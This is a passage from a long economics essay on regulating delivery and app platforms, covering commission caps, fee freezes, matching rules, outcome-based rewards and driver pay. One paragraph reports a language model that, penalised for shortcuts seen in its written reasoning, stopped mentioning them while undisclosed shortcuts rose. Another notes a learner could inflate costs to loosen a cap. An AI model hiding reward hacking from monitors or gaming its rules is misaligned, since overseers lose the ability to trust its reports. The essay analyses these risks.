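The before-and-after comparison shows how behaviour changed, but not how much anyone gained. To estimate the gains, Sullivan built a structural model, which represents each party's decisions and uses data to estimate their preferences and costs. In the model, platforms first set commissions and consumer fees. Restaurants then decide which platforms to join, weighing extra sales against fixed costs such as training staff and maintaining a menu, which average about $1,070 a month for DoorDash alone. Next, restaurants set their prices, and consumers decide what to eat and how to order it.

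Sullivan set diners' price sensitivity so that the model reproduces the fall in orders that followed the caps. Sullivan inferred the platforms' costs by assuming that their consumer fees maximise profit. This gives an average cost of $9.62 per DoorDash order, fairly close to the $8.20 that the consultancy McKinsey estimated for the industry. The similarity somewhat supports treating these companies as profit maximisers.

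Cutting the commission from 30% to 15% would save restaurants $4.04 per order if nobody changed their behaviour. The next table adds the behavioural responses one at a time, in dollars per order placed on platforms before the cut.

| Responses included | Restaurants' gain | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower commission only | $4.04 | none |
| Platforms also raise consumer fees | $2.89 | −$3.00 |
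| More restaurants also join platforms | $2.28 | −$2.39 |
| Restaurants also lower their prices | $0.92 | −$0.46 |

Higher consumer fees cost restaurants $1.15 per order because diners order less. Restaurants lose another 61 cents when more of them join, since each one that joins pays fixed costs and takes some of its new orders from other restaurants' direct sales. Price competition causes the largest loss, $1.36. Altogether, restaurants lose 77% of the direct gain. Apart from the loss caused by higher consumer fees, most of this is due to other restaurants rather than the platform.

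Consumers get much of that money back through wider choice and cheaper meals. Restaurants and consumers together gain 46 cents per order, but the platforms lose more than that, so total welfare falls. A city council might still reasonably favour the cap if it cares about local restaurants and residents but not about DoorDash's owners.

The drafts differ on how much consumers lose. In the 2024 draft, consumers lose more than platforms do, and total welfare falls by 8% of the surplus that consumers and restaurants get from platforms. Sullivan has since changed how the model estimates consumers' preferences and made platforms set consumer fees before restaurants join rather than afterwards. Either change could explain the difference, so the finding that restaurants gain and total welfare falls is more reliable than the estimate of how much consumers lose.

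Milder caps, between 23% and 30%, raise total welfare, but even the best, 26%, adds only $0.06 per order. The best level varies by county, from 23% at the tenth percentile to 40% at the ninetieth, and tends to be lower where restaurants are close together. In such places a lower commission attracts many more restaurants, and diners who stop using the platform can easily order directly.

These small gains are surprising, because Sullivan also finds that commissions are far too high. In the model, platforms free to choose both fees would charge an average commission of 35% and a consumer fee of $3.49, while the fees that maximise total welfare are 19% and $3.00. Platforms set commissions too high because they focus on the diners who might leave, who mostly look at the consumer fee, and overlook how much loyal diners would value more restaurants.

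A 15% cap brings the commission close to its ideal level but moves the consumer fee away from its own. Fewer diners then use the platform and benefit from the extra restaurants, so the benefits of the wider choice barely exceed the restaurants' costs of joining.

A merger would also lower commissions and raise consumer fees. If all the platforms set their fees jointly, Sullivan estimates that commissions would fall by 5.8 percentage points and consumer fees would rise by about $2.50 per order. Commissions would fall because a restaurant that has joined one platform can join another more cheaply, so a common owner gains more by attracting restaurants than separate rivals do. Total welfare would still fall by $0.29 per order, so a lower commission is poor evidence that a market has improved.

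The model's predicted commission of 35% is above the 30% that real platforms advertised, perhaps because they give up some profit now to build a larger network. The model also does not account for couriers' welfare or for the possibility that platforms will leave a city, cut service quality or change which restaurants they recommend.

New York City's cap no longer applies in its original form. The city made it permanent in 2021 and the platforms sued, but the City Council voted in 2025 to lift it. Mandel and Fung (2026), in *A Tale Of A Three-Sided Market*, describe the cap as rolled back and argue that it had reduced orders and revenue for small businesses. They write for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank critical of fee caps. Sullivan estimates that other caps also reduced platform orders, but that direct orders rose and restaurants' profits ended up slightly higher. A fall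 in platform orders alone therefore does not show that the cap hurt restaurants.

### Capping what both sides pay

Sullivan also simulates a rule that holds consumer fees at their original level while reducing the commission. At a commission of 18%, total welfare rises by $1.81 per order, about 30 times the gain from the best cap on commissions alone. Because the platform cannot raise diners' fees to make up for the lower commission, more diners use it and benefit when restaurants join and lower their prices.

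The $1.81 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. At 18%, platforms only just cover the cost of each order and have nothing left for fixed costs such as engineering. A real company might then leave the city or let its service deteriorate, but the model includes neither possibility. A regulator would probably have to allow a higher commission and accept a smaller gain.

Restaurants often lose from this two-sided rule, even though cities introduced the caps to help them. In 2023 slides presenting an earlier version of the work, also titled *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market*, Sullivan combined a 15% commission cap with a $1 limit on any increase in consumer fees. Total welfare and the number of restaurant orders both rose, but the share of orders that consumers placed directly fell by 12%, and restaurants were slightly worse off.

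The 2023 warning concerns restaurants' profits and the $1.81 concerns total welfare, so the two are compatible. When platform fees stay low, diners who used to order directly switch to the platform. Sullivan estimates that, without a cap, a restaurant earns an average of $7.29 above its costs on a direct order and $6.41 on a platform order. Restaurants also spend more on joining platforms and compete harder on price after joining. The rules in the two versions differ in detail, but Sullivan finds in both that consumers receive most of the gain.

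Restaurants as a group can therefore earn lower profits when more business goes through a platform, even though each one gains by joining. In the 2024 draft, abolishing delivery platforms would raise restaurants' profits by about $29 per resident per year, while consumers would lose about $48. The cap that helps restaurants most is probably not the one that produces the largest total gain.

A tax might serve the first of these regulators better. In the 2024 draft, a tax on platforms' commission revenue, with the proceeds going to restaurants, can be set at a rate that raises restaurants' profits as much as the cap does. It reduces total welfare less than the cap because it distorts the balance between commissions and consumer fees less. Restaurants gain only because they receive the revenue, so the policy depends on the government actually paying them.

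### One cap on a basket of fees

A regulator that caps each fee separately has to decide how to divide the total between buyers and sellers. Economists who studied telephone and power companies developed an alternative, which is to cap a weighted sum of the company's prices and let the company choose each one.

If the regulator caps the two-fee platform's total charge at $6, the platform charges each side $3, as it did under two separate $3 caps. The two rules lead to different fees if 12 − s sellers take part instead of 10 − s. Under the separate caps, the platform still charges each side $3 and makes 63 matches. Under the $6 total, it charges buyers $2 and sellers $4 and makes 64. Its profit rises from $252 to $256, and the combined surplus of buyers and sellers rises from $504 to $512, although sellers' surplus falls slightly.

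The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed which weights make such a cap work well. Suppose a company sells several products at prices pᵢ, and the rule is

Σ wᵢpᵢ ≤ P.

The company raises each price i until a further dollar would add λwᵢ to its profit, where wᵢ is the weight on that price in the cap and λ is the cap's shadow price. A small increase in price i costs customers qᵢ per dollar of increase, where qᵢ is the quantity they buy. If each wᵢ equals qᵢ at the resulting prices, a small increase in any price brings the company the same extra profit per dollar it costs customers. These prices, called Ramsey prices, do customers the least harm for the profit the company earns.

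To set these weights in advance, the regulator must forecast what customers will buy. In 1979, Ingo Vogelsang and Jörg Finsinger proposed avoiding this forecast by using last year's accounts. Under their rule, this year's prices multiplied by last year's quantities may not exceed last year's total costs.

Suppose the two-fee platform also has fixed costs of $72 per period. At fees of $4 and $4, it makes 36 matches and spends $144, or $4 per match, so next period's fees may total at most $4. Lower fees bring more matches, which reduces the fixed cost per match, and the limit falls to $3.13 and then $3.01. It settles at about $3, where the platform just covers all its costs. The regulator never has to estimate how buyers or sellers respond to fees.

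Vogelsang and Finsinger assumed that the company maximises each period's profit without considering later periods. David Sappington pointed out in 1980 that a forward-looking company may waste money on purpose, because higher costs this year loosen next year's cap. A reinforcement learner that gives enough weight to later rewards could learn the same strategy if its software controls spending as well as fees. The method is safer when the regulator can check the platform's costs independently.

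The weights also need to change for a two-sided market. When a higher fee drives away a restaurant, the diners who liked it lose too, and the quantity sold does not capture that loss. By Sullivan's estimates, platforms already take too little account of the value of restaurant choice, so a simple cap on the total fee would probably leave commissions too high relative to consumer fees. A regulator could weight commissions more heavily, but would then need to estimate what extra restaurants are worth to diners.

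A basket must also include every fee the platform can charge. Otherwise, the platform can add a new fee outside the basket and raise that fee while the weighted sum stays within the limit.

### Apple's charge on outside purchases

Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, shows how a company can respond to a restriction with a charge not mentioned in the rule. Apple used to forbid app developers to direct users to other ways of paying. A federal court banned that policy in 2021, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Get High Court Review Of Epic Case Sanctions*. The ban concerned a condition of access and did not set a price for that access.

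Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged a 27% commission on the resulting purchases, according to iClarified's *Apple Fires Back at Epic in Supreme Court App Store Appeal* (2026). Its standard commission inside apps was 30%. On a $10 purchase, a developer who used a link would pay Apple $2.70 instead of $3.00, but would also pay a card processor, typically about 30 cents. Apple's charge therefore removed nearly all the benefit of the right the court had given developers to send customers elsewhere.

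In 2025 a federal judge held Apple in contempt of court (Park, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal in Epic App Store Case*). The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling. Apple has asked the Supreme Court to overturn it, arguing that a court should not punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*).

If a company has to obey only a restriction's wording, the court or regulator must foresee every charge that could defeat the restriction's purpose. Requiring the company to respect the purpose as well lets the rule cover charges nobody had thought of, but leaves the company less certain about what is legal. The people at Apple who chose the 27% commission could at least read the court's reasons, but a learning platform's training objective would leave those reasons out.

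In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal of the App Store contempt finding (Constantin, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, 2026). In August, after a stay of roughly 24 hours expired, Apple proposed a 15% commission to comply with a lower court's demand for a large reduction (Law360, *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*). In mid-November, American developers were still paying Apple nothing on purchases made through outside links (Indie Tooling, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*, 2026). The Court will hear the case on 11 January 2027, and its decision could allow Apple to charge for those purchases again.

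## Fixed fees with matching left free

A rule that fixes every fee still lets the platform choose which seller each buyer sees. The platform could defeat the rule by sending buyers wherever it earns the most. But the most encouraging result in the simulation by Wang and colleagues comes from a platform with fixed fees and free choice over matching.

The fees were fixed at the levels that were most profitable without a shock: a registration fee of 1.2 for buyers and 2.0 for sellers, and a 10% commission. When the shock came, the platform could respond only by changing its recommendations.

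### Two rules and a quality threshold

At the start of each period, the platform chooses a quality threshold between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.8, it considers every registered seller who would give the buyer at least 80% of the value of the best match. It also chooses one of two rules for picking among these sellers.

The profit-driven rule picks the most expensive seller, who brings in the most revenue because every seller pays the same 10%.

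The seller-aware rule favours sellers who have gained little from the platform. Each seller starts the period at −2 because of the registration fee and moves up with each sale. If any sellers above the threshold have yet to cover the fee, the rule picks the one closest to covering it. Once they have all covered it, the rule picks the one with the smallest surplus. Sales therefore tend to go to one seller until it breaks even, then to the next, whereas sharing them equally could leave several sellers just short of covering the fee.

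At a threshold of 1, only the best match qualifies, so both rules give the same result. The platform therefore has 21 options in all.

### Why keeping weaker sellers paid

Before and during the shock, the platform mostly used the seller-aware rule. It accepted somewhat worse matches during the shock, when buyers could hardly shop anywhere else. As the shock faded, it tended to raise the threshold and sometimes switched to the profit-driven rule.

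The frozen fees explain most of this, because registration can bring in 32 per period and the commission only about 4. Diverting a request from a seller who charges 0.4 to one who charges 0.6 earns the platform only 0.02 more in commission, so it would have to divert all 100 requests in a period this way to make up for losing one seller's registration fee.

Helping a seller break even is a much better use of requests for the platform. After production costs of 30% and the commission of 0.04, a seller who charges 0.4 keeps 0.24 per sale and needs nine sales to cover the fee. If those nine sales decide whether the seller registers again, each brings the platform about 0.22 of next period's fee, more than five times the commission.

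Wang and colleagues compared this platform with one that charged the same fees but always recommended the best match. The surplus row below is welfare minus revenue.

| | Best match | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 973 | 989 |
| Platform revenue | 242 | 261 |
| Buyers' and sellers' surplus | 731 | 728 |
| Bankrupt, all sellers | 44% | 34% |
| Bankrupt, core sellers | 30% | 21% |
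| Bankrupt, niche sellers | 23% | 10% |
| Bankrupt, cheap sellers | 86% | 78% |

Learned matching raised revenue by 8% and welfare by less than 2%. The platform took the whole gain in welfare, and the combined surplus of buyers and sellers barely changed. More sellers survived, but this probably meant poorer matches for buyers.

With no rule, 57% of sellers went bankrupt. Freezing the fees lowered that rate by 13 percentage points, and learned matching lowered it by another ten.

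Cheap sellers failed almost as often as they did with no rule, when 81% of them failed. A seller charging 0.2 needs 17 sales to cover the registration fee, but an equal share of the requests would bring only ten. The seller-aware rule may even work against such sellers. A first sale brings an expensive seller closer to breaking even than a cheap one, so if both qualify for the next request, the expensive seller gets it. A regulator who wants to protect cheap sellers would also need to lower the registration fee.

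### Caps that covered only some restaurants

American cities also left matching free when they capped delivery commissions in 2020, and the outcome looks much worse. Li and Wang (2024), in *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, studied 14 places, nearly all cities, that introduced caps between April and July 2020. They report that the caps covered independent restaurants but not chains.

Like Sullivan, Li and Wang compared changes in places with and without a cap, using staggered difference-in-differences, which suits rules that start on different dates. The comparison group included restaurants in 54 places that adopted caps later. They estimated takeout orders from phone location data by counting visits under 20 minutes, which include couriers collecting meals. To estimate sales, they combined these data with card payments. They also downloaded one large platform's page for each city every week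 to see which restaurants it listed.

| Outcome | Change after a cap |
|---|---|
| Independents' takeout orders | −2.5% |
| Independents' sales, net of commission | −3.9% |
| Chains' takeout orders | +4.5% |
| Chains' sales, net of commission | +4.5% |
| Share of listed restaurants from other cities | +3.5 percentage points |
| Share of listed restaurants that are independent | −1.3 percentage points |
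| Average delivery fee | +$0.42 |
| Estimated delivery time | +1 minute |

The platform seems to have moved its recommendations towards restaurants that still paid the full commission. The shifts are modest, since about 60% of the restaurants on a typical city's page were already outside the city. But chains gained more in areas where they were common, which fits this explanation because the platform could more easily replace an independent with a chain there.

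Li and Wang estimate that listing more distant restaurants accounts for only about 8 cents of the 42-cent increase in the delivery fee. The rest looks like the see-saw effect.

The evidence that independents lost money overall is weaker. On the platforms, their sales fell by 2.0%, but the amount they kept after commission rose by 4.2%. Their losses came from other sales, including takeout that customers ordered directly, which fell by 2.9%. Li and Wang suggest that people who no longer noticed a restaurant in the app also stopped ordering from it directly. But Sullivan found that direct orders rose under the same kind of cap.

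Li and Wang's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. When the commission falls from 30% to 15%, a restaurant keeps 85% of each sale instead of 70%. If its platform sales fall by 2%, the amount it keeps should rise by about 19%, not 4.2%, and a 19% gain would probably outweigh the lost takeout orders. The difference may arise because the card records cover whole postcodes, so Li and Wang had to estimate each restaurant's sales. They also calculate that the platforms' responses reduced the platforms' loss of commission income from 30% to 18%. This has a similar problem, because halving the rate should roughly halve the commission from independents, but they estimate a fall of only 26%.

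The pandemic may also have affected independents and chains differently. Most of the independents offered table service, and most of the chains sold fast food. In a city with a stricter lockdown, independents could therefore have lost business and chains gained it even without a cap. The results hold when Li and Wang match restaurants on local Covid cases and on how much residents stayed at home, but these measures may miss other differences between cities. The changes in the listings are more direct evidence of what the platform did, although some restaurants may have dropped off the page because they closed temporarily.

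### Why the same freedom had opposite effects

When a platform sends one more order to seller i, it gains roughly

τᵢpᵢ + FᵢΔqᵢ,

where τᵢ is the seller's commission rate, pᵢ is the price of the order and Fᵢ is the seller's registration fee. Δqᵢ is how much the order raises the chance that the seller registers again.

In the simulation, every seller pays the same rates and most of the revenue comes from registration fees, so the platform gains most by sending an order to a seller who might otherwise leave. Delivery platforms, however, earn from restaurants mainly through commission, so the commission on each order, τᵢpᵢ, matters most. On a $30 meal, a platform collects $9 from a chain that pays 30% and $4.50 from an independent whose rate is capped at 15%. The platform immediately earns $4.50 more by sending the diner to the chain.

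A platform funded by commission loses future income when a restaurant closes. But the loss is small if the restaurant's customers order from another one on the same platform, and it disappears if that restaurant pays a higher rate.

The simulation and the capped cities therefore differ in two ways, and either could change the result by itself. If a 15% cap covered every restaurant, the platform would earn $4.50 on a $30 meal from any of them, so it would have no reason to prefer chains, though it would still prefer expensive meals. If the simulated platform charged some sellers a lower registration fee, it would have less reason to direct orders to them to keep them in business. A study comparing caps that cover every restaurant with caps that exempt chains could show how much of the harm came from uneven coverage.

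A platform that earns more from some matches than from others can distort matching even without a cap. Ma cites a 2019 antitrust case in which the European Commission alleged that Amazon directed buyers to sellers who paid it for storage and delivery, and obscured better deals elsewhere.

A law requiring the platform to recommend the best match might have protected independents in the capped cities, provided someone could check the rankings. In the simulation, however, it would bankrupt more sellers and leave buyers and sellers together hardly better off. A regulator can avoid having to decide whether to impose such a law by making sure that the platform earns the same from every seller. In a shorter article with the same title, Li and Wang similarly recommend that neighbouring cities adopt the same cap, so that platforms gain nothing by listing restaurants across the border.

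A platform that earned more from registration fees would have a stronger interest in keeping sellers in business, but those fees also burden the cheapest sellers most.

### How much welfare self-interested matching can cost

Ma also studies a market where the platform controls only the matching, again with one item per buyer and seller. The platform decides which new sellers to introduce to each buyer and takes a fixed percentage of each sale between people it introduced. Competition sets prices at the highest level that still clears the market.

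Suppose Ana would pay $10 for a meal from either a noodle bar or a grill. Ben would pay $10 at the noodle bar, which he already knows, but only $1 at the grill. Each place has one meal left, which costs nothing to make. Welfare is highest, at $20, if the platform introduces Ana to the grill, because Ben then buys from the noodle bar directly. The platform takes its commission on Ana's $10 meal.

The platform can earn slightly more by introducing Ana to the noodle bar and Ben to the grill. Ana and Ben then compete for the noodle bar's meal, which pushes its price to $10. Ana buys it, and Ben buys from the grill for $1. The platform earns commission on $11 of sales, but welfare is only $11. With a 30% commission, the platform has gained 30 cents and total welfare has fallen by $9.

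If Ben cared even less for the grill, the loss would approach half of the best possible welfare. Ma proves that in any market, the best possible welfare is at most Hₖ + 1 times the actual welfare, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and k is the smaller of the number of buyers and the number of sellers. With ten of each, the market achieves at least 25% of the best possible welfare. This guarantee weakens slowly as the market grows, to about 16% with 100 of each. Ma conjectures that the true worst case is a loss of half in markets of any size.

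The limit exists because a platform can turn much of the welfare it creates into revenue. Ma shows that if k introductions would together raise welfare by ΔW, some subset of them would produce sales worth at least ΔW/Hₖ. This subset can be found by starting with all k introductions and repeatedly dropping the one that brings in the least revenue. Dropping an introduction never reduces welfare by more than the price of the sale it made possible, so either the remaining sales are valuable or little welfare has been lost. The platform therefore would not choose introductions that wasted too much welfare, because others would earn it more.

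When each buyer values every seller's item equally, the platform's most profitable introductions lose no welfare. Total welfare is then highest when the buyers who value the items most get them, and these buyers can also pay the most.

These guarantees depend on the platform earning the same percentage from every seller. If it earns 30% from some and 15% from others, the same reasoning gives only a weaker limit of 2Hₖ + 1, which guarantees about 15% of the best possible welfare with ten buyers and ten sellers. Uneven caps therefore weaken both the guarantee and the platform's incentive to treat sellers alike.

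Welfare also does not measure what the cities wanted to protect. If a diner likes a chain's burger as much as an independent's, moving the order to the chain does not reduce welfare, but the independent loses a sale. Sellers in Ma's market also cannot go bankrupt, so the guarantees do not cover the benefit that made free matching valuable in the simulation.

### If the platform expects a freeze

Wang and colleagues argue that a freeze is practical because the regulator can use the platform's own fees and needs no special knowledge. This works only if the platform chose those fees without a freeze in mind. In the simulation, the researchers calculated the frozen fees separately, so the platform could not influence them.

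The two-fee platform shows what could happen otherwise. It normally charges buyers and sellers $4 each. Suppose that in a crisis 13 − b buyers and 13 − s sellers take part, instead of 10 − b and 10 − s. The platform would then earn the most, $512 per period, by charging each side $5. With both fees frozen at $4, it would earn $486.

Suppose the platform knows that a six-period crisis starts next period and that the regulator will freeze whatever fees it charges today. Its best choice is to raise both fees to about $4.90 immediately, so the freeze achieves almost nothing. The increase costs the platform $13 in the last normal period and earns it an extra $26 in each period of the crisis.

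Even a small chance of a freeze raises the platform's best fee. If each normal period carries a 10% chance that the next one will bring a crisis and a freeze, the best fee is $4.48. With a 1% chance, it is $4.08. Charging slightly more than the fee that earns the most in normal periods reduces the platform's profit very little, so a small risk is enough to justify the increase. But buyers and sellers would pay the higher fee in every normal period, whether or not a crisis follows.

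The regulator can reduce this problem by basing the freeze on older fees. If it uses an average over the previous 12 periods, and the platform knows all along when the crisis will start, the platform's best fee falls from $4.90 to $4.43, because it has to give up profit for much longer. Using fees from before anyone was discussing a freeze is better still. That is easy in the first crisis but harder in later ones, when the platform will remember the earlier freeze.

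A freeze could also discourage low introductory fees. A young platform often charges less than its most profitable fee to attract users, and it would be reluctant to do so if a freeze during a crisis might lock in the low fee.

### When costs change

The simulated platform has no costs, so a freeze can never make it lose money on a sale. A real delivery company has to pay couriers, and their pay may rise in a crisis.

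Suppose the two-fee platform's cost per match rises from $2 to $5 while both fees are frozen at $4. Its profit halves, from $216 to $108. Without the freeze, it would charge $5 on each side, and matches would fall from 36 to 25. So buyers and sellers benefit from the freeze as long as the platform accepts the lower profit. If the cost rises above $8, the platform loses money on every match.

Before costs get that high, the platform can also respond by changing its matches, which the regulator has left free. Suppose it collects $8 per delivery, and a nearby delivery costs $4 while a distant one costs $7. If courier pay rises by $2 per trip, nearby deliveries still earn $2 but distant ones lose $1. The platform can then stop recommending distant restaurants while keeping its fees where the regulator froze them. Diners who would have paid another dollar to order from those restaurants lose that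 option.

A freeze also stops fees from falling. If the two-fee platform's cost fell to 50 cents per match, it would maximise profit by cutting each fee to $3.50. A cap of $4 would allow this, so a cap on every fee is usually safer than a strict freeze. In the simulation, the difference between a cap and a freeze would probably be small, because the platform charged nearly the maximum when Wang and colleagues capped all three fees.

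To deal with rising costs, the regulator could link the limit to an outside measure, such as average courier wages in the region. The platform could then recover industry-wide cost increases but would gain nothing by wasting money.

### A wider choice of matching rules

The result also depends on Wang and colleagues giving the platform only two rules to choose from, one of which they designed to help struggling sellers. The platform had to apply the same rule to every request in a period, whereas a real ranking system can treat each buyer-seller pair differently.

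A platform with complete freedom over matching could earn at least 261, because more options cannot reduce its maximum revenue. Welfare could rise or fall. For example, a platform that could target individual sellers might let the cheapest ones go out of business. The 17 sales that keep one seller with a price of 0.2 in business are nearly enough to keep two sellers with a price of 0.4, which would pay the platform two registration fees instead of one.

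The platform could also sell places in its recommendations. The delivery platform whose pages Li and Wang downloaded had started offering sponsored listings in November 2019, though they saw only a few and left them out of their analysis. A freeze on registration fees and commissions would not cover such payments. Sellers who paid more for placement would then be worth more to the platform, even if all sellers faced the same frozen fees, and the platform would again have a reason to steer buyers away from those who pay less. A freeze that leaves matching free therefore also has to cover payments for placement.

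## Rules tied to pay and to measured outcomes

Caps, taxes and freezes apply to particular fees, so the platform can still adjust other things. A regulator could instead charge or pay the platform according to results, such as how much users gain or workers earn, and let it choose the fees and matches.

### Paying for users' surplus

Wang and colleagues tested this idea in its ideal form. They rewarded their simulated platform with its revenue plus 0.4 times the surplus that buyers and sellers gained on it, and still let it choose all three fees. The share of sellers going bankrupt fell from 57% to 29%, and welfare after the shock returned to about its earlier level. The failure rate fell from 81% to 43% among cheap sellers and from 45% to 17% among niche ones. Each group did better than it would have with no platform, which no tax or cap achieved for cheap sellers.

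Suppose a regulator pays the two-fee platform 40 cents for each dollar of buyers' and sellers' surplus. When a higher fee moves a dollar from a user to the platform, the platform now gains only 60 cents, because it loses 40 cents of the reward. If the higher fee drives users away, the platform loses both their fees and the reward on their surplus. Its most profitable fee falls from $4 to $2.50 on each side, matches rise from 36 to about 56, and welfare rises from $432 to $591.

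This would cost the treasury $169 per period. The regulator could get the platform to set the same fees at no cost to the treasury by charging it 40 cents for each dollar by which users' surplus fell below $422, the level it reaches at those fees.

A platform's accounts do not show surplus. A diner who pays $20 for a meal might have been willing to pay $21 or $40. To measure surplus, a regulator would need to know that limit, each restaurant's costs, and what diners and restaurants would have done without the platform. Even the simulated platform has no data on those alternatives.

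Wang and colleagues' reward is also an inexact measure of the platform's contribution, because it counts all the surplus from trades on the platform. Suppose a meal is worth 0.8 to a buyer who could collect it at a cost of 0.1. Ordering through the platform makes the buyer only 0.1 better off before fees, but the platform gets credit for the full 0.8. The platform therefore has some incentive to attract trades that would have happened without it.

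A regulator has to base a rule on something it can measure, such as delivery times, hourly pay or the number of restaurants still open. The platform will then optimise that measure alongside its profit.

### When a measure stands in for the goal

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) worked out the consequences in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, and a principal can pay only for what it can measure. Suppose a city can measure how fast couriers deliver but not how safely they ride. Let B₁ be the value to the city of a little more effort on speed, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on safety. The best payment per unit of speed is

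α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The Cs describe how the cost of effort on each task rises with effort on either task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of chance in the measure. A large company can tolerate risk, so r is close to zero and the denominator is close to one. The important term is then C₁₂/C₂₂, the effort on safety that the agent gives up for each extra unit of effort on speed.

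If a unit of speed is worth $10 to the city, a unit of safety is worth $8, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of safety, the city should pay $6 per unit of speed rather than $10. If a unit of safety is worth $20, the city should pay nothing for speed, even though it values speed and can measure it perfectly. Paying nothing is tolerable under Holmström and Milgrom's assumption that the agent makes some effort on both tasks anyway. A company that would spend nothing on safety unless forced to has no safety effort to protect.

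Holmström and Milgrom also find that an employer who cannot measure the main job well should restrict the employee's other activities instead of offering stronger rewards. A regulator in the same position has a reason to prefer restrictions to taxes or bonuses. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, so that C₁₂ is negative, the conclusion reverses and the regulator should pay more than $10 for speed.

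Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more extreme case, in which software keeps optimising a fixed objective for as long as it can. People care about L attributes of the world, but the objective mentions fewer than L of them. More of any attribute is always better, and limited resources mean that the software cannot increase them all forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people eventually end up worse off than any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes, under two conditions:

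- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Diminishing benefits from each attribute, with costs that do not vanish, are roughly enough to guarantee this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

The paper illustrates the idea with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Their total utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1,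 while people's total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being stop falling at zero. The second condition matters for real platforms too. If a rule leaves out restaurants' profits, restaurants can close, but they cannot lose money without limit. The theorem therefore does not imply that every incomplete rule ends in disaster. But when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their system with high diversity and well-being, utility rises at first and falls later, so a regulator that looked only at a rule's first few months could badly misjudge it.

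They propose two solutions. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any rise in the score is a real improvement. This combines a reward with restrictions, but the regulator would have to know everything that needs protecting. The other is to keep revising the objective to include whatever people currently care about most at the margin. In the example, that would be whichever attributes had fallen lowest. This works only if the regulator revises the objective faster than the software can do damage and the software does not waste resources.

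Sometimes the learner can change the measurement without changing the behaviour behind it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes such an accident in training a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the penalty look successful. Fining a platform for violations that appear in its records would similarly give it a reason to keep worse records.

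### A tax on amplifying hate speech

Solferino (2026), in *Platform-Driven Hate Speech*, applies the idea of taxing harm to social media. The model treats hate speech as an infection. People who post it recruit others, and the platform speeds this up by an amount γ, its level of amplification. The rate of spread is β₀(1 + φγ), where β₀ is the rate without amplification and φ is the strength of the effect. If I is the share of people spreading hate speech, the platform earns

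aI(P₀ + γ) − bγ²/2 − τγ,

where a is its revenue per unit of attention, P₀ is the attention such posts get without help, b sets the cost of amplification, and τ is the tax. The government chooses τ to minimise the harm from spreaders and their victims plus the economic cost of taxation, less the revenue.

Without a tax, the platform chooses a γ of 0.43, and 7.9% of people spread hate speech. Solferino calculates that the best tax, 0.122 per unit of amplification, brings γ to zero and reduces the share of spreaders to 0.4%.

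That figure is unreliable. With the paper's parameters, each spreader recruits two others at the start of an outbreak even when the platform amplifies nothing, so hate speech would persist. When I solve the paper's steady-state conditions at the two levels of amplification, spreaders fall from about 3.1% to 2.1%, so the tax still helps, but much less than that figure suggests.

The model also assumes that the government knows the platform's profit function, how hate speech spreads, and how much harm each spreader and victim represents. With less information, the government could not predict how the platform would respond to a given tax. It also has to observe γ to collect the tax, which Solferino acknowledges would require internal data that platforms are reluctant to share.

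Solferino suggests taxing something easier to observe, such as the amount of hate speech a platform removes or the attention that flagged posts receive. Both taxes could backfire, because a platform would pay less if it removed less hate speech or flagged fewer posts. Someone other than the platform would need to do the counting.

### Paying ride-hailing drivers for the time they wait

New York City's minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers depends on a measured outcome, the share of drivers' time on the app that they spend with passengers. This share is called the utilisation rate. The standard took effect in February 2019 and followed a proposal by the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich (2018) in *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers*. The original minimum for a trip, in dollars, was

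(0.287 × minutes + 0.631 × miles) / U,

where U is the utilisation rate. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission set U at 58%, so a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles paid at least $23.

Dividing by U, the share of time drivers are busy, makes the companies pay for waiting time. A driver who is busy 58% of the time has about 35 paid minutes in an hour. The formula pays 49 cents for each, which comes to $17.22 an hour. If drivers are busy only half the time and the commission updates U to match, each paid minute earns 57 cents and the hourly total is still $17.22. The payment per mile is meant to cover the car's expenses.

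A company can lower this cost by finding its drivers more trips, as the city intended, or by keeping some drivers off the app. Suppose 100 drivers are logged on and 50 have passengers. If the company locks out 14 of the drivers who are waiting, U rises from 50% to 58% with no extra trips. Once the formula reflects the new rate, the company pays for 86 hours of drivers' time each hour instead of 100, which saves it $241.

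Lyft began locking drivers out at quiet times in June 2019, and Uber followed in September. Both companies did so again in 2024, when lower utilisation threatened to raise the minimum. Drivers who got onto the app spent less time looking for passengers, which saved fuel. Those locked out earned nothing but still had to pay for their cars, and the utilisation rate did not count their time.

In June 2025 the commission raised the minimum by 5% and restricted lockouts, partly by requiring companies to give drivers notice. Notice helps drivers plan their day, but a company still gains as much from having fewer of them waiting. A formula removes that gain only if it counts locked-out time as waiting time or uses a utilisation rate from before the lockouts began.

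### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

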